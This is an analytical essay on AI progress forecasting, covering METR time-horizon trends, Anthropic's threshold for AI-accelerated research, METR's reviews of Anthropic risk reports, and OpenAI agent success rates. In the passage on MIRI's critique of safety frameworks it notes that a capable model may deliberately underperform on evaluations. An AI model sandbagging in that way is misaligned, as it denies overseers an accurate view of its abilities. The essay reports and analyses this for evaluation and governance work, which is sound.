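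The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model.

The choice determines how much each model affects the fit. Suppose a curve gives an early model a horizon of 20 seconds when the true value is 2 seconds, and a recent model 150 minutes when the true value is 137. The first estimate is ten times the true value, and the second is only about 9% too high. But a fit that squares errors in minutes gives the second error nearly 1,900 times as much weight. Such a fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest few models, whose horizons happened to lie close to a straight line.

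Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation for a slowdown. They divided a model's ability into its base ability, which comes mainly from more data and larger models, and the gain from training it to reason step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. In their formula the two multiply:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each part follows its own S-curve, and the γs are constants. For models without reasoning, the second part is zero. The fitted turning points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning became the main source of growth just as base ability began to level off, so the total kept growing.

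Aircraft are a real example of such a relay. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, engineers pushed propellers, turbojets and ramjets to their limits one after another. The airspeed record rose with each, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

Ge and colleagues proved that multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points produces growth that looks exponential at first and eventually levels off. In that simplified case, the percentage growth rate can only fall, because each component's rate falls over time. But growth in horizons had been speeding up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The fitted formula can produce this kind of acceleration, since reasoning starts from zero and adds to an existing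 ability, but the theorem does not explain it.

### How the next models compared

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which for the single S-curve was June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling could hardly be higher than about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the month the paper appeared, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours or more in May. Even the lower end of METR's range for Mythos Preview was well above the ceiling.

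Astral Codex Ten put the paper first in a list of S-curves that forecasters had drawn too early. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write *AI 2027* and so had a stake in the argument, but the single S-curve did fail. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. They did not present the curve as a forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

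Their two-part formula needs a separate test, because its projection stayed close to METR's original trend until about July 2026. Both were too low by then. The original trend, a doubling every seven months, gives only about four hours by May 2026 when extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes. That is a quarter of METR's estimate for Mythos Preview. METR's November update put the doubling time at 3.6 months, so growth did not level off in the following months either.

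A defender of the two-part account could answer that developers had found another source of improvement in the meantime. Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if no breakthrough as large as reasoning came along, and left it to others to judge whether one would. This makes the account hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute any further growth to a new component, and nobody can list the components in advance.

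### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

The failure of one S-curve does not rule out another with a higher ceiling. If an exponential would have reached the value E, a logistic curve that starts out at the same rate, far below its ceiling K, reaches approximately

E / (1 + E/K)

The shortfall is therefore tiny until E is a sizeable fraction of K. In the example below, the horizon initially doubles every four months and has a ceiling of 100 hours.

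| Months from the turning point | Exponential | S-curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | 6.3 hours | 5.9 hours | 6% |
| −12 | 12.5 hours | 11.1 hours | 11% |
| −8 | 25 hours | 20 hours | 20% |
| −4 | 50 hours | 33 hours | 33% |
| 0 | 100 hours | 50 hours | 50% |
| +4 | 200 hours | 67 hours | 67% |
| +12 | 800 hours | 89 hours | 89% |

METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from less than half its central estimate to more than four times that estimate. A single result that uncertain could not show even the 50% shortfall at the turning point. Results from several models together would be clearer, but an analyst would probably fit a new exponential to them and report a slightly longer doubling time.

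The ceiling is even harder to estimate. Suppose exponential growth would have produced a horizon of 16 hours by today. With a ceiling of 160 hours, today's horizon would be 14.5 hours, and with a ceiling of 1,600 hours, it would be 15.8. An evaluator would have to measure today's horizon to within a few per cent to tell whether AI will stop at one month of work or at ten months.

An accelerating curve is just as hard to recognise. From March 2025 to November 2026, a period of 20 months, the *AI 2027* curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last gives 48-fold growth, and a steady doubling every 3.6 months gives 47-fold. Halfway through that period, the two curves differ by about a quarter. But in the 12 months after November 2026, the steady curve gives tenfold growth and the accelerating one 74-fold.

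In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested the problem on METR's real results. His statistical model lets AI ability follow one of four shapes over time: a straight line, which means that horizons grow exponentially; a quadratic curve, which accelerates; a power law, which can bend either way; or a saturating curve, which levels off. He scored each shape on how well it predicted results he had left out of the fit, and the scores were so close that he considered all four equally good.

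Their forecasts were far apart. The table gives the average date at which AI would have a 50% chance of completing tasks of each length, with the 95% range in brackets.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
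| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss used models released up to about the end of 2025, so the differences between the rows matter more than the dates. The ranges are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. He also calculated each range as if its own curve shape were right, so none of them covers the largest source of uncertainty, which is which shape is right.

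He also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, as in *AI 2027*. In this kind of analysis, the researcher starts with a range of plausible dates and uses the data to narrow it. The range hardly changed, so METR's results contained almost no information about when, or whether, such a date would come.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019, and that he expected only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period well. When Moss added the older models, the four shapes still scored about equally, although no smooth curve followed the change of pace around 2024 very well. His power-law fit did, however, count against the possibility that growth had already been slowing steadily.

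### A rule for trends nobody understands

If the data can't determine the shape of the curve, a forecaster can study what drives the trend, as Carey did with the cost of training runs. For trends whose causes are unknown, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The reasoning starts from the idea that an observer comes across the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If AI's rapid growth began in 2019, it is seven years old. It will end within two more years only if its total life is less than nine years, which means that more than 7/9 of it has passed. The chance of that is

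1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22%

In general, a trend that has lasted *a* years ends within the next *b* years with probability *b* / (*a* + *b*). This probability is one half when *b* equals *a*, so the median forecast for a trend that has lasted seven years is another seven. This is a Pareto distribution, and Alexander wonders in passing what it would even mean to assume one for AI.

The rule's result depends on when the trend began, and several starting dates fit the evidence. If the trend began with GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017, it is nine years old and the chance is 18%. The chance rises to 50% if the faster growth since 2024 is counted as a separate trend, now about two years old.

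The assumption that people observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because they notice trends when growth is spectacular. Investors who noticed the growth of internet traffic in 1996 were seeing the last months of an exceptional period. Forecasters also know something about what affects AI progress, such as the limits on electric power and on what companies can spend. That knowledge should move their estimates away from 22%, though the direction may not be obvious.

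"Ending" here means any change in the trend, including a speedup. METR's seven-month doubling trend ended around 2024 because horizons began to grow faster. A forecaster who had used the rule to predict a slowdown would have correctly expected the trend to end but been wrong about the direction of the change.

### The choice of axis

The dispute over exponential growth also depends on the unit of measurement. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland expects the ECI to rise linearly as developers use exponentially more computing and better methods, and treats this as equivalent to exponential growth in time horizons. Suppose each doubling of the horizon adds 5 points to such an index. Going from 1 hour to 16 hours takes four doublings and adds 20 points, as does going from 16 hours to 256 hours. An analyst can therefore call the same progress steady or explosive,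 depending on whether they plot the index or the horizon.

Neither hours nor index points are a natural unit for AI capability. Hours have a concrete meaning, but nobody has shown that a 200-hour task is twice as hard for AI as a 100-hour one. An index doesn't require that assumption, but its points have no meaning outside the index. Percentage scores have to level off, because no model can score more than 100%. *AI 2027* used an S-curve for RE-Bench scores and a curve that rises to infinity for time horizons, although both were meant to describe the same AI systems.

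The turning point of June 2025 appears only when horizons are plotted in minutes on a linear scale. On METR's logarithmic chart, a logistic curve bends downwards from the beginning and has no turning point. The infinite horizon in *AI 2027* also results partly from measuring ability by task length. In a hypothetical case, AI's ability rises by one point a year, week-long tasks have a difficulty of 2 points, century-long tasks have a difficulty of 3, and no task is harder than 3.1. The horizon would then go from a week to a century in a year, and to infinity about five weeks later, even though ability kept rising at the same rate.

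The date when AI can first complete a particular task, such as breaking into a company's network unaided, does not depend on the scale used to measure progress. A forecaster can therefore make a testable prediction of that date without choosing a unit, but has to specify one when predicting that progress "will stay exponential." The choice of scale still affects forecasts, because a straight line on one chart can be a curve on another, and people tend to extend whatever looks straight.

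## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

AI companies usually base their safety thresholds on what a model can do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic also has a threshold based on speed, which is met when AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. To apply this threshold, the company has to measure a growth rate and work out what caused it.

### How company safety frameworks work

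A safety framework is a company's published policy on when its models need stronger protection. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require the company to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or security that stops thieves from copying the model. The company tests each new model to see how close it is to a threshold.

Under the March 2025 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic applied a basic set of safeguards to all its models and a stricter set to any model that could help substantially with weapons of mass destruction or do AI research on its own. It promised that if it could not put the stricter set in place, it would pause development until it could. Anthropic has since begun to publish risk reports, in which it argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its current models are.

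In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have long warned that superintelligent AI would probably end in disaster, published a critique of such policies at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that the companies treat a model's test results as its true abilities. Tests give only a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out an ability, and a capable model may deliberately do badly.

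Suppose evaluators think a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous skill, and their tests detect the skill 80% of the time when it is present. If the tests find nothing, the chance is still about 5%. A company that then treats the model as below the threshold ignores that 5%.

Collman and his co-authors also complain that the frameworks cover only risks that someone has already identified. Anthropic left out highly persuasive AI because it did not yet understand the danger well enough, although it had promised to show that no threat outside its evaluations was substantial. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including a figure for dangers nobody has thought of, and to say how much risk would make them stop. NASA publishes estimates of this kind, but none of the five frameworks includes a way to produce them.

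A figure for unknown dangers would be a guess, and the *Reactor Safety Study* shows how badly experts can misjudge their uncertainty even about pumps and valves. Collman and colleagues accept that it would be a guess, but argue that others can criticise and improve a published guess. They add that companies have a commercial reason not to publish one. Their point about tests is stronger because it holds whether or not anyone can estimate the total.

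### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

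METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

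The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told employees that the survey would help it decide whether to rule out a higher safety level, and put the key question under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 participants at first chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, then wrote that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Because Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, the follow-up could not have made the result less reassuring. METR saw no sign, however, that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

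METR doubts that people can judge well how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had ruled out only the full automation of research, but AI could speed up progress enormously by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Such reports could appear only after release, so their absence cannot help a company decide whether to release a model.

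In October 2026, METR reviewed the section on misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) in a later Anthropic risk report. METR's best guess was again that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

### A threshold defined by speed

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 covers acceleration without full automation. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting the threshold. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

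The first condition depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a company's capability index used to rise by 10 points a year on average and by 12 in its best sustained period, and now rises by 20. Progress is twice as fast as the average but only about 1.7 times as fast as in the best period, so the company has not reached the threshold.

A growth rate also takes time to measure. If progress doubled in speed overnight, an analyst who averaged over the past 12 months would see a 1.5-fold increase after six months and the full doubling only after a year. By then the company would have made as much progress as it previously made in two years. The policy also counts progress that Anthropic *expects*, so the company can act sooner, but then it has to rely on a forecast.

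The second condition requires only that AI is a plausible cause, so Anthropic cannot avoid the threshold by pointing out that the cause is uncertain. However, a doubling that came entirely from new staff or more chips would not count, even though it would give outsiders just as little time to prepare for the resulting models.

Anthropic came close to the threshold almost immediately. In its public risk report in August, it described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

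METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors in the documents for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

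### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published that review alongside a much larger study of whether Anthropic's research was speeding up. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though it accepts free use of companies' models.

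The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the scores' rate of increase after October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
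| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The 95% interval covers only errors in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and assume a distribution for the difficulty of benchmark tasks, and most of the alternatives it tried fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the acceleration look larger than it is.

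The unreleased models made a lasting change more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and rule out the explanation that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump while progress otherwise continued at its old rate. With public models alone, one could still argue for that explanation.

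METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had contributed a lot in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. If progress was twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast, which is slightly below Anthropic's threshold on a strict reading. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, reads the policy more loosely and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

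Reasoning models are another possible cause, and Epoch AI found that they seemed to drive the acceleration it measured. But the first one came out in September 2024, well inside METR's baseline period. Reasoning models could explain a further speed-up after October 2025 only if the gains from reasoning grew faster.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The public index scores are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold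 acceleration, so readers who believe the figure of 2 are mainly trusting METR's judgement.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates in three steps that the gain in labour is about tenfold.

The first step separates training compute from algorithmic improvements, which Cotra calls compute multipliers. The two combine to give

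effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, or 225-fold growth. If training compute still grows only fivefold, algorithms must become 45 times as efficient. Since 45 is about 3 to the power of 3.5, algorithms have to improve 3.5 times as fast as before. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it came from AI.

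The second step assumes that finding compute multipliers takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and that the two matter equally. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function:

speed of research = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute is no higher than it would have been anyway, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour, because the square root of 9 is 3. The range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9. The exponent has a large effect on this result:

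| Exponent on labour | Labour needed for 2 times the speed | Labour needed for 3 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10-fold | 39-fold |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4-fold | 9-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.7-fold | 4.8-fold |

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, and the human workforce does not grow faster to compensate, so AI has to add more and more labour to maintain the new pace. To account for several months of this, Cotra raises her estimate from 4–9 to about 10, a number she calls very uncertain.

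Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way and duplicate work. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same gain by hiring any number of people.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this closely matches her estimate, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In a spring survey on AI use by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. After Anthropic reported that Mythos had made employees four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the question had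 been and how long people had spent answering it.

A calculation based on the code Anthropic's staff write gives a much lower figure. They merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Under the same kind of formula, an eightfold increase in code then makes a researcher 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the researcher is twice as productive.

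Applying Cotra's first two steps in reverse to Kwa's figure of 2.8 gives a 1.7-fold speedup in algorithmic research and only about a 1.3- to 1.5-fold speedup in overall progress. Kwa's figure is older than METR's assessment and covers only coding, so it and Cotra's tenfold gain could both be right if AI's help grew quickly over the summer or extended well beyond code. If neither happened, Cotra's tenfold gain is too high.

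### What could break the extrapolation

The acceleration could compound, because better AI speeds up researchers, who then produce the next improvement sooner. Cotra argues that if it does, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within a year.

A simple example shows how this can happen so quickly. Suppose progress that used to take a year now takes six months, and each further step of that size doubles the speed again. The next steps take three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on, so infinitely many steps fit into 12 months. The shrinking doubling times in *AI 2027* follow the same arithmetic. If each step took only 10% less time than the last, they would all fit into five years instead.

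The forecast therefore depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, which one measured doubling of speed does not show. The acceleration could also be less than twofold, or AI could have caused less of it than METR thinks. Before the report, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The need to run experiments may also limit how much research speeds up. Under Cotra's formula, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research ten times as fast without any extra chips for experiments. In practice, researchers may run out of useful things to do while they wait for results. One Anthropic employee told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. But a large training run takes months, however quickly someone writes the code for it. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck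 or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Work that AI can't do yet may also limit the overall speedup. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading a task means doing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Some of the ratings behind the estimate came from Claude itself. If AI made that 26% of the work take no time and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, so the real gain is larger. But if every part of a job is essential, AI must speed up at least 90% of it to make the whole job go ten times as fast.

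Finally, METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. An AI that improves rapidly at these may improve more slowly at choosing research directions. If research comes to depend on those choices, the loop will slow down.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published more detailed figures on how its researchers use AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

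In a second report of the same name, published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents succeeded without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures in the first two rows below. The other rows come from fitting METR's logistic formula to those figures, assuming typical task lengths of 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes for the two groups.

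| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. But the calculation estimates a whole curve from only two success rates, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of tasks that OpenAI counted. OpenAI also warns that researchers changed what they asked agents to do. The models improved less than the table suggests if researchers learned to delegate more suitable tasks, and more if they delegated harder ones.

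Success also varied with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

A hypothetical example shows how much a 46% success rate might help. A researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take her three hours, then spends half an hour checking each result. Checking takes five hours and redoing the failures takes another 16, so she finishes 30 hours of work in 21, a 1.4-fold speed-up. At March's success rate of 23%, the speed-up would have been less than 1.1-fold. Even if the agents never failed, the time spent checking would limit the speed-up to sixfold.

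Researchers can gain more than this by having agents try ideas that nobody would otherwise have time for. The Rundown AI reports that by October, agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to have the best agents for three months. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, the agents increase its output about 1.7-fold. This estimate is based on a hypothetical question about a different company, but it is far below 10 or 12.

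Interviewees at OpenAI still criticised the agents' research judgement. OpenAI had sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the interviewees credited people with those ideas. But they said the coding agent Codex had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### Naam's comparison and the replies

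Ramez Naam uses the OpenAI figures, along with similar ones from Google, to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong. He estimated METR-style horizons from models' ECI scores and compared them with the companies' records of real work. Besides the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps at 80% success, he found that the original *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's. For the strongest models of 1 September, his extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. He also found that the gap was widening.

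In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. Time horizons grow exponentially while the index rises steadily, so a modest error in a model's score becomes a large error in hours. This makes the exact ratio doubtful, but OpenAI's success rates on real tasks are low regardless of the index.

Anthropic may also be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam has little data from Anthropic and criticises the company for not publishing more. But if horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress, so Anthropic would need to be about that far ahead of OpenAI to match the extrapolation in its own work.

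The third objection is that some tasks may be impossible, because the instructions were unclear or the idea could never have worked. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are like this. An agent then has to solve 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. On the success curve that METR's results imply for GPT-5, tasks must be about 5.5 times shorter for 94% success than for 80%. Impossible tasks could therefore turn a true sixfold gap into a measured 33-fold gap. They matter less at 50% success, which may be one reason OpenAI's 50% horizon looks closer to METR's trend.

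Naam's evidence is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of real projects a company can safely hand over to AI agents. It is weaker evidence against acceleration, because researchers can speed up even while their agents still fail half the time.

### Perplexity as a limit

Anthropic's threshold applies only to Anthropic. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended.

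Perplexity is another way to express a model's loss, equal to e^loss when loss is measured in natural logarithms. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A developer can calculate perplexity without timing human experts, and unlike a benchmark, it has no maximum score for models to reach.

The choice of yardstick also affects how fast AI seems to be accelerating:

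| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of OpenAI's models | Falls 0.022 a year | Falls 0.156 a year | 7.1 |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | | | 1.9 |
| METR's time horizons, compared with 2019 to early 2025 | Double every 7 months | Double every 3.6 months | 1.9 |
| METR's time horizons, compared with its January 2026 estimate | Double every 4 months | Double every 3.6 months | 1.1 |

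A rule against progress doubling in speed would clearly apply under the first measure and clearly not under the last, though the rows cover different models and periods.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with OpenAI, but argued against using perplexity as the limit. He objected that it is easy to game and leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89 without further safeguards, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the limit, but the more capable o3 would not have.

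Kaplan also warned that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could stop training its model to predict text better and use the computing power to train it to solve problems instead. The model would then become more capable while its perplexity stayed the same.
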